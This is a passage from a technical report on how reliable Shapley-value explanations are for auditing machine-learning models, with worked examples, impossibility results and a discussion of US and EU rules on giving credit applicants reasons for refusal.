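For one record $X$ and coalition $S$, the round brackets contain the difference between the expected output $v_X(S)$ and the average prediction plus the network's attributions for the features in $S$. The weights $\pi(S)$ make the Shapley values the best solution. KernelSHAP solves this problem separately for each record, but the network has to solve it for all records at once, and the expectation $\mathbb E_X$ averages its errors over the data distribution.

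Rare records therefore have little influence on the training. Suppose the explainer's typical error is 1 on ordinary records and 10 on an unfamiliar kind that makes up 20 of 10,000 training records. Its average squared error is then

$$0.998\times1^2+0.002\times10^2\approx1.2$$

Eliminating the large errors would lower this only from 1.2 to 1. If the training data contain no such records, the loss does not depend on them, and the network can only extrapolate its attributions for them. This adds to the problems described earlier, because the network would be extrapolating even if the right attributions were easy to compute.

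The explainer in the study also compressed extreme values before processing them. It scaled each numerical feature by its interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and then applied tanh, which levels off at 1. With the usual form of this scaling and normally distributed data, values 10 and 50 standard deviations above the median both end up within a millionth of 1. The explainer therefore receives almost the same input for both, although in a linear model the true marginal attribution of the second would be five times as large. The effect was probably smaller in this study, because the models' risk scores could not exceed 1.

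An auditor can partly check the explainer on a new record by testing whether the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. The training procedure penalised attributions that did not add up, but it seems not to have forced them to. A large gap would show that the explainer is failing on that record, but attributions can add up correctly and still be wrong. The check cannot detect failures if the software rescales the attributions to make them add up.

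*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports the explainer's accuracy only as averages, with no separate figures for unusual cases. The test sets had at most 200 records each, so a group that made up 2% of the data would have had about four. The averages varied considerably by type of explanation. The table shows how often the network's top feature matched the top feature from a slower KernelSHAP calculation.

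| Kind | Same top feature | Odds ratio for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 90% | 1.20 |
| Filtered | 90% | 1.30 |
| Uniform | 86% | 1.02 |
| Mean | 83% | 1.49 |
| Joint-marginal | 82% | 1.20 |
| Marginal | 80% | 1.11 |
| Conditional | 63% | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 1.55 |

The two kinds that the network imitated worst raised confidence most. This could be a coincidence, since there were only eight kinds. Still, reviewers gained the most confidence from explanations that often ranked the wrong feature first, even judged by the method they were supposed to imitate.

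That standard was approximate. For the conditional version, the researchers gave more weight to background records that resembled the case, but they used only 100 records. Few or none of these would resemble an unusual case, so even a perfect imitation of the standard would reproduce the errors caused by having too little similar data.

*Selective Explanations* (2024) describes a method for reducing the imitation error, which predicts which inputs the network will explain poorly and improves those explanations with a slower calculation. In the paper's experiments, this raised the quality of the worst explanations. The method would be a sensible addition to a live system, but it can't correct the slower calculation when that is wrong for lack of data.

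### Reviews of unfamiliar cases

Neither study tested whether Shapley values help people recognise or handle a novel case, because the dog study's out-of-distribution condition didn't include Shapley values and the case-review study, which did use them, didn't separate familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this directly.

The 3,735 reviews are public, but reanalysing them would probably not settle the question. If 2% of the cases were unusual, there would be about 75 reviews of them, or roughly eight for each of the eight explanations and the control. A study would need about 350 reviews of unusual cases with the explanation and 350 without to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70%, so researchers would have to select unusual cases deliberately.

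*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports randomised experiments with people on both familiar and out-of-distribution examples. Interactive explanations did not improve how well people and AI performed together, but they tended to make the AI's help seem more useful. The fraud result also showed a subjective benefit without a measured improvement in decisions. The wider evidence is more mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites studies in which explanations made people rely more on AI whether or not it was right, and others in which they reduced excessive reliance and improved decisions.

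People can correct a model that has seen too little data, at least under favourable conditions. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately trained a model of bicycle rentals on too few records, and it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. After practising on 16 examples with feedback, 42 participants predicted rentals for new cases with an average error of 99, compared with 121 for the model. In 33% of questions, they also correctly identified the regions where the model was most wrong, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

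The participants saw curves of each feature's effect on the prediction. In a purely additive model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is the height of its curve at the record's value, minus the curve's average. A curve gives the reviewer more information than a single Shapley value, so a strange rise at high wind speeds is easy to see in the curve but not in one bar of a chart. Everyone in the study saw the same curves, so the improvement could also have come from the feedback or from common sense about cycling. The researchers had also told participants that the model was imperfect.

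The closest match to the missing experiment is *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), which asked two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to judge whether forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use were reliable. For half of the forecasts, the researchers had lowered the recent consumption figures in cold months and raised them in warm ones, so that they clashed with the season. Every reviewing run saw the forecast, the inputs and the SHAP values. Some also saw a written explanation that another run of these models had produced from the SHAP values.

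| | Altered weeks flagged as unreliable | Ordinary weeks flagged as unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values only | 30% | 5% |
| SHAP values and written explanation | 15% | 1.7% |

The reviewers already missed 70% of the altered weeks without the text, and they missed 85% with it. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the text reduced the reviewers' ability to detect unreliable forecasts. But the reviewers also flagged fewer ordinary weeks when they had the text, and that drop was proportionally larger. The text did not clearly make them worse at telling altered weeks from ordinary ones, but it seems to have made them more willing to call any forecast reliable, so an auditor using it would still miss more of the bad forecasts.

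No reviewer judged the altered weeks without SHAP values, so the experiment cannot show what the values contributed. In a separate task with unaltered weeks, the language models estimated the size of the forecast's error both with and without SHAP values. They chose the right range 38% of the time with the values and 36% without them, which is no clear difference.

The researchers suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, for instance when a value falls outside the usual range in the training data. In this case, the warning would have to compare consumption with what is typical for the time of year, because low consumption is normal in summer.

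## What an exact attribution would tell an auditor about model behaviour

Even an attribution with no estimation error describes only one prediction. Many of an auditor's questions are about other inputs, such as whether the score would have changed if one value had been slightly higher. To answer them, the auditor has to infer from the attribution how the model behaves nearby. Two sets of theorems show how weak that inference can be, and it is weakest for inputs far from the background data.

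A model with only four possible inputs already shows the difficulty. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) work through it in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Each of its two features is 0 or 1, and the outputs are:

| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |

All four inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent and the marginal and conditional definitions agree. The average output is 0.75. It is 1 if only $x_1=1$ is known and 1.25 if only $x_2=1$ is known. At the input (1, 1), the attributions are therefore

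$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1.25)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

Changing $x_2$ at this input leaves the output at 1, while changing $x_1$ raises it to 1.5. Yet the exact attributions give $x_1$ zero and $x_2$ all the credit. This happens because the effect of $x_1$ is positive when it is added first and negative when it is added second, and the two cancel when averaged.

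Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function and favour one based on whether the known features guarantee the prediction. Here, only the coalitions that contain $x_1$ guarantee it, so a Shapley value built on that function would give $x_1$ all the credit.

### The auditor's question as a test

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat the auditor's question as a hypothesis test. The auditor has two competing hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, for example that the output rises as a feature increases or that it falls. A test is any rule that uses the attributions to pick one hypothesis, perhaps partly at random.

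A model with a single feature shows what can go wrong. With one feature, the attribution is simply the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose the background values of $x$ all lie between −3 and 3, and the input to explain is $x=5$. Consider three models that return 0 for every $x$ up to 4 and differ only beyond that:

| Model | Output beyond $x=4$ | Attribution at $x=5$ | Output at $x=5.1$ |
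|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Rising | $10(x-4)(x-5)$ | 0 | 1.1 |
| Falling | $-10(x-4)(x-5)$ | 0 | −1.1 |

At $x=5$, the last two models have slopes of 10 and −10, but all three attributions are zero. Nonzero attributions can also be equal when the slopes differ. If we add $5(x-4)$ to each output for $x>4$, every attribution becomes 5 and the slopes become 5, 15 and −5. In the last model, the feature then has a positive attribution even though increasing it would lower the output.

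Any test based on the attribution sees the same number for the rising and the falling model. If it answers "rising" with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ for one and $1-p$ for the other. These two probabilities add up to 1, which the auditor could also achieve by tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version. Call the test's lowest chance of being right over all models of one kind its specificity, and its lowest chance over all models of the other kind its sensitivity. Then

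$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le1$$

The theorem applies to attribution methods with two of the properties in Shapley's proof, completeness (the adding-up property) and linearity (the one about weighted sums). Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, one of the methods in the study of dog pictures, have both. The theorem does not cover conditional Shapley values.

These properties carry the one-feature example over to any number of features. Take any model $f$ and add a function $g$ of feature $j$ alone. The marginal attributions of the other features stay the same, and

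$$\phi_j(f+g)=\phi_j(f)+g(x^*_j)-\mathbb E\left[g(X_j)\right]$$

If $g$ is zero at the input and averages zero over the background data, no attribution changes. But $g$ can still have any slope at $x^*_j$, so the auditor cannot recover the combined model's slope there from the attributions.

The argument works only if the model class is flexible enough to include both $f$ and $f+g$. Bilodeau and colleagues call this requirement moderate and say that neural networks easily meet it. Some of the background data must also lie outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about, because otherwise nothing could offset a local change in $g$.

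The worst case may be uncommon. If $f+g$ and $f-g$ are equally plausible, the auditor also does no better than guessing on average, but training might favour one of them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also reports experiments with trained neural networks, on tasks that included finding changes that would improve a person's outcome and spotting features the model should not rely on. Tests based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing, even though the models were not designed to make them fail.

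### When all the background data are far away

The theorem also applies to ordinary inputs, but there an auditor has other evidence. To change the slope noticeably around $x=0$, we would have to change the predictions for many real records, and the developer's accuracy tests might expose the difference. The models that are flat, rising and falling around $x=5$ make identical predictions for every record in the data, so no accuracy test on those records could distinguish them.

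An input's distance from the background data also affects what its attribution measures. The marginal calculation compares the output at the known $x_1$ with outputs at values of $x_1$ from the background data. If $x_1$ is standard normal, the share of those values within 0.1 of the input is about 8% at $x_1=0$, 1.1% at $x_1=2$, and about 3 in ten million at $x_1=5$. At $x_1=5$, nearly all comparisons are with distant values, so the attribution contains almost no information about the effect of small changes in $x_1$.

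It becomes more useful if the auditor knows that the model is smooth. Suppose the model has one feature, the background is a single record at distance $D$ below the input, and the slope of the model changes by at most $\beta$ per unit. The attribution divided by $D$ is the average slope between the two points, and the slope at the input itself must lie in the range

$$\frac{\phi}{D}\pm\frac{\beta D}{2}$$

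The table takes $\beta=1$ and an average slope of 1.

| Distance to the background record | Attribution | Possible slopes at the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 5 | 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 |

The largest attribution in the table is the least informative. At distances up to 2, the auditor can rule out that the output falls as the feature rises, but at a distance of 5 they can't. For an ordinary input, the auditor could choose a nearby record as the background, but an out-of-distribution input may not have one, and an auditor who invents a record is no longer relying on the data.

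### What an explanation rules out

The hypothesis test concerns one question at a time. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation tells its reader anything at all about the model's other predictions. Their November 2026 version defines this in steps:

1. Start with all the models the auditor considers possible, such as all decision trees.
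2. Keep those that make the observed prediction for the input.
3. Of these, keep those that would also receive the same explanation.
4. Draw a random sample of other inputs from the data distribution, and compare the predictions that the models left after step 2 could make for the sample with those that the models left after step 3 could make.

The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, the last set of models can produce fewer patterns of predictions. It is uninformative if it almost never reduces that number, however large the sample.

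Marginal Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Apart from the model's average output, they depend only on its outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with the input. With continuous features, a random sample almost surely contains no such point. We can therefore put a tiny leaf around each sampled point, give it any output we like, and adjust the output in some other region to restore the average. This can change every prediction for the sample without changing the attributions.

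Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for such trees. They prove the same for models that add up one curve per feature, if each curve can have any number of steps. The attributions for such a model reveal the height of each curve at the input, but if a curve can jump anywhere, its height at one point does not constrain its height elsewhere.

Limiting the tree's depth changes the result. Suppose one feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The model predicts 1 at $x=0.9$, with an attribution of 0.8, so the average prediction is 0.2. The auditor also knows that it predicts 0 at $x=0.1$. If the tree has only one split, it must return 0 below the split and 1 above it, and an average of 0.2 puts the split at 0.8. The auditor then knows the model's prediction for every input, including that lowering $x$ from 0.9 to 0.79 would change the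 prediction from 1 to 0. If the tree could have any depth, its prediction at 0.79 could be anything.

For trees with a known maximum depth, the general proof works in much the same way. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, and once enough predictions have accounted for every leaf, the average prediction limits what the tree can predict elsewhere. The proof uses only the sum of the attributions, which reveals the average prediction, and not how the explanation divides that sum among the features. SHAP software usually reports the average prediction anyway, so the positive result does not show that the individual attributions add useful information.

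An explanation could also meet the definition of "informative" and still leave open the auditor's question of how the model behaves near an out-of-distribution input. It meets the definition if it restricts the model's predictions anywhere in the data, and random samples from the data practically never include points near such an input. Günther and colleagues describe meeting the definition as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

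Auditors should also be careful about which models they treat as simple. Many deployed models add up hundreds of shallow trees, and the sum can be more complex than any one tree. For example, 500 trees that each split once on the same feature can together produce a curve with 501 levels.

### Two models that agree on all real data

The marginal calculation evaluates the model at off-manifold points, which can make an explanation uninformative even when the model is simple. Günther and colleagues show this with functions that are constant within each cell of a grid. Marginal attributions for these functions are informative if the data cover the whole grid, but if two features are always equal, so that all the data lie on the diagonal, the attributions are uninformative once the average prediction is known to be zero.

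In a small version, both features can be low, medium or high, they always match, and each level is equally common. The auditor wants to explain an input where both are low. The table compares three models. The third column gives the output for the two combinations in which only $x_1$ is low, and the fourth gives the output for the two in which only $x_2$ is low.

| Model | Outputs on real data (low, medium, high) | Only $x_1$ low | Only $x_2$ low | Attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
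|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, −0.2, −0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 and 0 |
| B | 0.6, −0.2, −0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 and 0.6 |
| C | 0.6, −0.8, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 and 0 |

Models A and B make the same predictions on every input that occurs, but their attributions are reversed. Model C has the same attributions as A but makes different predictions on real inputs. The division of credit depends entirely on cells that contain no data, so the predictions on the diagonal can change without affecting it.

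If the input breaks the pattern, as when one of two matching sensors fails, those empty cells are the ones the auditor needs to know about. The attributions give some information about them, but only through averages. If the model returned 1 and 0.8 in the two cells of the third column, instead of 0.9 in each, no attribution in the table would change.

### When an auditor can still infer something

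Both results concern what an auditor can conclude about every model in a broad class, so they don't show that attributions are usually misleading for the models people train. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful hints for exploring data or debugging code, where a wrong hint does little harm. They are more concerned about high-risk uses, where people expect explanations to be reliable.

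Their proof for trees also needs continuous features. With yes-or-no features, many records share exact values with the input, so the attributions do restrict other predictions. In the four-input model at the start of this section, if an auditor knows the prediction and the two attributions, any one of the other three outputs determines the remaining two. This restriction weakens quickly as the number of features grows, since twenty yes-or-no features give 20 attributions but about a million possible inputs.

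A developer can also supply the missing knowledge about the model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with an explanation card, which accompanies an explanation and states how far it holds and what the reader may conclude from it. The card for SHAP, designed for medical diagnosis, shows several explanations so that the reader can see whether they are stable. It also gives information on whether the attributions connect to the prediction, which they can do only if the features do not interact strongly.

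Such a card would show the difference between the one-feature models above. At $x=4.9$, 5 and 5.1, the rising model has attributions of −0.9, 0 and 1.1, and the falling model has 0.9, 0 and −1.1. With one feature, however, the differences between attributions are the differences between the model's outputs. An auditor could get them by running the model three times, whereas a single KernelSHAP explanation with 1,000 coalitions and 100 background records takes 100,000 runs.

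### Querying the model near the input

Bilodeau and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. Once the auditor has defined the task concretely, repeatedly evaluating the model can work better than complex attribution methods. Suppose an auditor is examining the predicted risk for a patient with an unusual combination of test results. They could proceed as follows:

1. State the behaviour in question and the region to search, for example whether the predicted risk exceeds 20% when blood pressure is up to 10 points higher and the other results vary within measurement error.
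2. Draw inputs at random from that region.
3. Run the deployed model on each of them.
4. Compare the share of inputs that show the behaviour with a threshold chosen in advance.

The number of queries an auditor needs depends on how rare the behaviour is within the region. If it occurs in a share $p$ of the region, all $n$ queries miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor needs 29 queries if the share is 10%, 299 if it is 1% and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 queries is enough to estimate the share to within about three percentage points. None of these numbers depends directly on how many features the model has.

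The number of features matters when the behaviour requires several of them to change together. If each of ten features has to fall in a particular half of its range, the behaviour occupies 1/1,024 of the region, and finding it takes about 3,100 queries. With 20 such features, it would take about 3 million. This many queries may be feasible for a small model on the auditor's own computer, but probably not through a service that charges for each prediction.

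Queries can miss unusual behaviour confined to a very narrow region, just as any finite set of explanations can miss the tiny leaves in the proof for trees. But if 299 random queries find none, the auditor can be 95% confident that such behaviour occupies less than 1% of the region sampled. Knowledge about the model can support stronger conclusions. For example, if the output changes by at most 10 per unit of one feature, queries spaced 0.02 apart along that feature determine the output to within 0.1 everywhere between them.

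Attributions could help an auditor decide which features to test first, but the four-input model shows that it is risky to skip features with zero attribution. Testing 100 features one at a time, with one higher and one lower value each, takes 200 runs. This can miss features that substitute for each other, like the interchangeable code words in the medical notes. Testing all 4,950 pairs, with four combinations each, would take 19,800 runs.

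The meaning of a model's output also depends on where the query falls in the input space. If the auditor raises a patient's blood pressure in the input and leaves related measurements unchanged, the query may be off the data manifold. The output shows how the model responds to that combination, but it doesn't predict what would happen to a patient whose blood pressure really rose, since other measurements would probably change too. For an out-of-distribution input, the auditor may have no data showing which combinations are realistic.

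An auditor also cannot tell from queries alone whether a prediction is correct. If a decision tree was trained only on men, the auditor could confirm with thousands of queries that it ignores sex. To judge its predictions for women, the auditor would still need outcomes for women, or reliable medical knowledge about how the disease differs between the sexes.

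## Reasons for refusing credit to an unusual applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses an application to tell the applicant why. If a model made the decision, attributions are an obvious way to find the reasons, but an error in them can then lead the lender to give the applicant a wrong reason. Neither the Act nor the regulation mentions Shapley values, so what this section says about them is inference except where it describes a legal text.

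### What the US rule requires

Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, the lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It must either state its reasons or explain how to obtain them. The statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough.

In *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on this section, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says the reasons must "accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored. It must include every principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness would be unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. It need not explain how or why a factor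 counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no required number of reasons but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

The rule that a lender's stated reasons must be factors it actually scored favours marginal Shapley values over conditional ones. Conditional values can give a nonzero value to a feature that the model does not use, and a lender that listed such a feature in its refusal letter would appear to break the rule.

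### Comparing the applicant with an average

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and select the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average can come from all applicants, or only from those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results "substantially similar" to those of either method.

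Suppose the system is a scorecard that gives $s_j(x_j)$ points for factor $j$ and adds them up. If $G$ is the comparison group, then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_G\left[s_j(X_j)\right]-s_j(x^*_j)}_{\text{applicant's shortfall on factor }j}=-\phi_j$$

where $\phi_j$ is the marginal Shapley value with $G$ as the background data. This is the rule for additive models given earlier. For a scorecard, the commentary therefore describes marginal Shapley values with two possible sets of background data.

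The match doesn't hold for a neural network or a large set of trees, because these models have no separate score for each factor. Shapley values are a natural way to extend the calculation to them, but the commentary doesn't define what "substantially similar" would mean when its own methods produce no result for comparison.

### An invented applicant

Suppose a surgeon who earns \$300,000 a year and moved to the United States eight months ago applies for a loan. Few people with such a high income have such a short credit history. The lender uses a scorecard with a pass mark of 0. The average applicant scores 0.60 and the surgeon scores −0.62.

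| Factor | Attribution, compared with all applicants | Attribution, compared with applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | −0.90 | −0.75 |
| Number of open accounts | −0.60 | −0.52 |
| Recent credit inquiries | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| Length of residence | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| Length of employment | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| Income | +1.10 | +1.15 |
| Total | −1.22 | −0.67 |

If the lender compares the surgeon with all applicants and gives four reasons, the fourth is length of residence. Its attribution is −0.22, only 0.03 further from zero than the −0.19 for length of employment. An error of 0.05 in each could change these to −0.17 and −0.24, which would make length of employment the fourth reason instead. Errors of this size could not displace any of the first three reasons, because the third leads the fourth by 0.19. Errors affect the ranking of attributions less than their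 sizes, but only where the gaps between them are wide.

An error of 0.05 can easily occur. If the points for a factor have a standard deviation of 0.5 across applicants, an average over 100 background records has a standard error of 0.05. If both factors have independent errors of that size, the fourth reason would be wrong about one time in three. With 10,000 records, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the problem practically disappears. A lender using marginal values can therefore remove this error easily, and with a scorecard it could use the exact averages.

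More background records would help much less with conditional values, because few of them resemble the surgeon. If the standard errors were 0.2, the third and fourth reasons would swap places about one time in four.

A wrong fourth reason would do little harm here, since length of residence and length of employment both improve with time. The choice of comparison group matters more. People who just pass also tend to have many recent inquiries, so using them as the comparison group cuts the surgeon's shortfall on that factor from 0.41 to 0.14. Inquiries then drop from third place to fifth and off the list of four reasons. Every number in the table is exact, and the results differ only because the background data do, as in the earlier income example. The commentary expressly permits both comparison groups.

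The omitted factor is also the one the surgeon could most easily change, by not applying for more credit cards. Listing all five factors would solve the problem. The commentary advises against long lists but doesn't forbid them.

The surgeon might still see inquiries mentioned. If the lender used a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if inquiries are among them. But those factors explain the bureau's score, and according to the commentary, disclosing them does not satisfy the lender's duty under ECOA.

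### When the combination is the reason

So far, the surgeon's unusual combination of income and credit history has not mattered, because a scorecard treats each factor separately. Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a model in which income and credit history interact. Only a handful of people in the training data had high incomes and short histories, and several of them defaulted, so the model gives this combination a very low score. The new pass mark is −1.5.

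| | Ordinary income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 0 | 1 |
| Short credit history | −1 | −2 |

Only the surgeon's combination fails. Compared with a typical applicant, who has an ordinary income and a long history, the surgeon gets these attributions:

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12\bigl(-2-(-1)\bigr)=0,\qquad \phi_{\text{history}}=\tfrac12(-1-0)+\tfrac12(-2-1)=-2$$

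The letter would name credit history and leave out income. But an applicant with an equally short history and an ordinary income would have got the loan, so the high income was just as necessary for the refusal. Income's attribution is zero because its two opposite effects cancel, as in the earlier model with four possible inputs.

The applicants who just passed are those with ordinary incomes and short histories, since −1 is the lowest passing score. If they are the comparison group, the result is reversed:

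| Comparison group | Attribution of income | Attribution of credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Typical applicants | 0 | −2 |
| Applicants who just passed | −1 | 0 |

The two lists of reasons now have nothing in common, although neither contains estimation error. Each is also misleading by itself. A surgeon who earns \$300,000 and sees "income" listed as a reason would probably assume the lender had misread the application.

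The most accurate letter would name both factors. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, but it doesn't specify whether a combination of factors can be one or how to detect such a combination. In this case the lender could detect it by running the model on the other three combinations.

A cautious lender might instead send unusual applications to a person. The commentary has rules for such mixed systems, though they were not written with unusual applicants in mind. If a score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal, and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's review. If the lender refuses automatically because of one negative factor, it must disclose that factor. It is unclear how this rule would apply if software refused the surgeon for being too far from the training data. A Mahalanobis distance depends on the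 applicant's whole combination of features, and "unlike our previous customers" may well be too vague to count as a specific reason.

### The withdrawn circulars and the bank guidance

The CFPB used to have two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. An endnote warned that post-hoc explanations, which include Shapley values, only approximate the model, and it required lenders to be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation. *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when the listed reasons are not the real ones.

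The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, in a Federal Register (2025) notice that also covered dozens of other guidance documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026. Liput's (2026) trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on the same subject on May 5, 2026. Its description matches the 2022 circular so closely that the number may be a mistake for 2022-03, and a lender should not rely on the report without an official text.

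The legal duty remains after the withdrawal because it comes from the Act, the regulation and its commentary. Regulation B changed on July 21, 2026, but the amendments listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, not the statement of reasons.

Lenders no longer have the endnote on validation, which was the closest the bureau came to an accuracy standard for Shapley-value explanations, though it specified neither a permitted error nor a test. JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month*, a review of 2025, reports that examiners had criticised car lenders for not validating that their methods of selecting reasons produced accurate results. The remaining requirement to "accurately describe" the scored factors also has no numerical threshold, and it has no separate provision for applicants unlike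 the lender's earlier customers. A lender could therefore validate its explanations on average and miss all the errors that affect people like the surgeon.

Bank guidance on model risk does not fill this gap. On April 17, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies issued new guidance on how banks should test, validate and monitor models, excluding generative and agentic AI. The OCC's bulletin announcing it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), replaces guidance from 2011 and rescinds a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, but mentions neither explanations nor unusual applicants. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, so regulators cannot use it to require any level of accuracy in explanations. The accounting firm KPMG notes that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of the law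 or unsafe practices. An inaccurate letter could lead to such action, but only because it breaches Regulation B.

The OCC also has a new framework for supervising banks' use of AI. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports criticism of it by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The group argues that the framework fails to address the risk that AI models will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. Better Markets has also called for independent audits of lending models, which the duty to give reasons does not require.

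### The European rules

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

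Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is outside that chapter but depends on the chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so a delay could in practice postpone the right it grants as well. A lender or applicant should check the date in the current consolidated text before relying on it.

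The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough to show which personal data the assessment used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step in the calculation would not be enough.

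The word "actually" rules out a plausible but false explanation. But like Article 86, the judgment does not set an allowed margin of error, require a particular explanation method or include a separate rule for unusual people.

The Court suggested that a lender could adequately explain a decision by telling the applicant how far different personal data would have led to a different result. An attribution provides this information only for some models. With the scorecard, the surgeon needs another 0.62 points. Raising credit history to the average for all applicants would add 0.90 and secure the loan, while doing the same for the number of accounts would add 0.60 and fall just short. With the interacting model, either an ordinary income or a long credit history would have been enough, but the comparison with typical applicants gives income an attribution of zero. The lender would have to rerun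 the model with a different income to give the surgeon the explanation the Court described.
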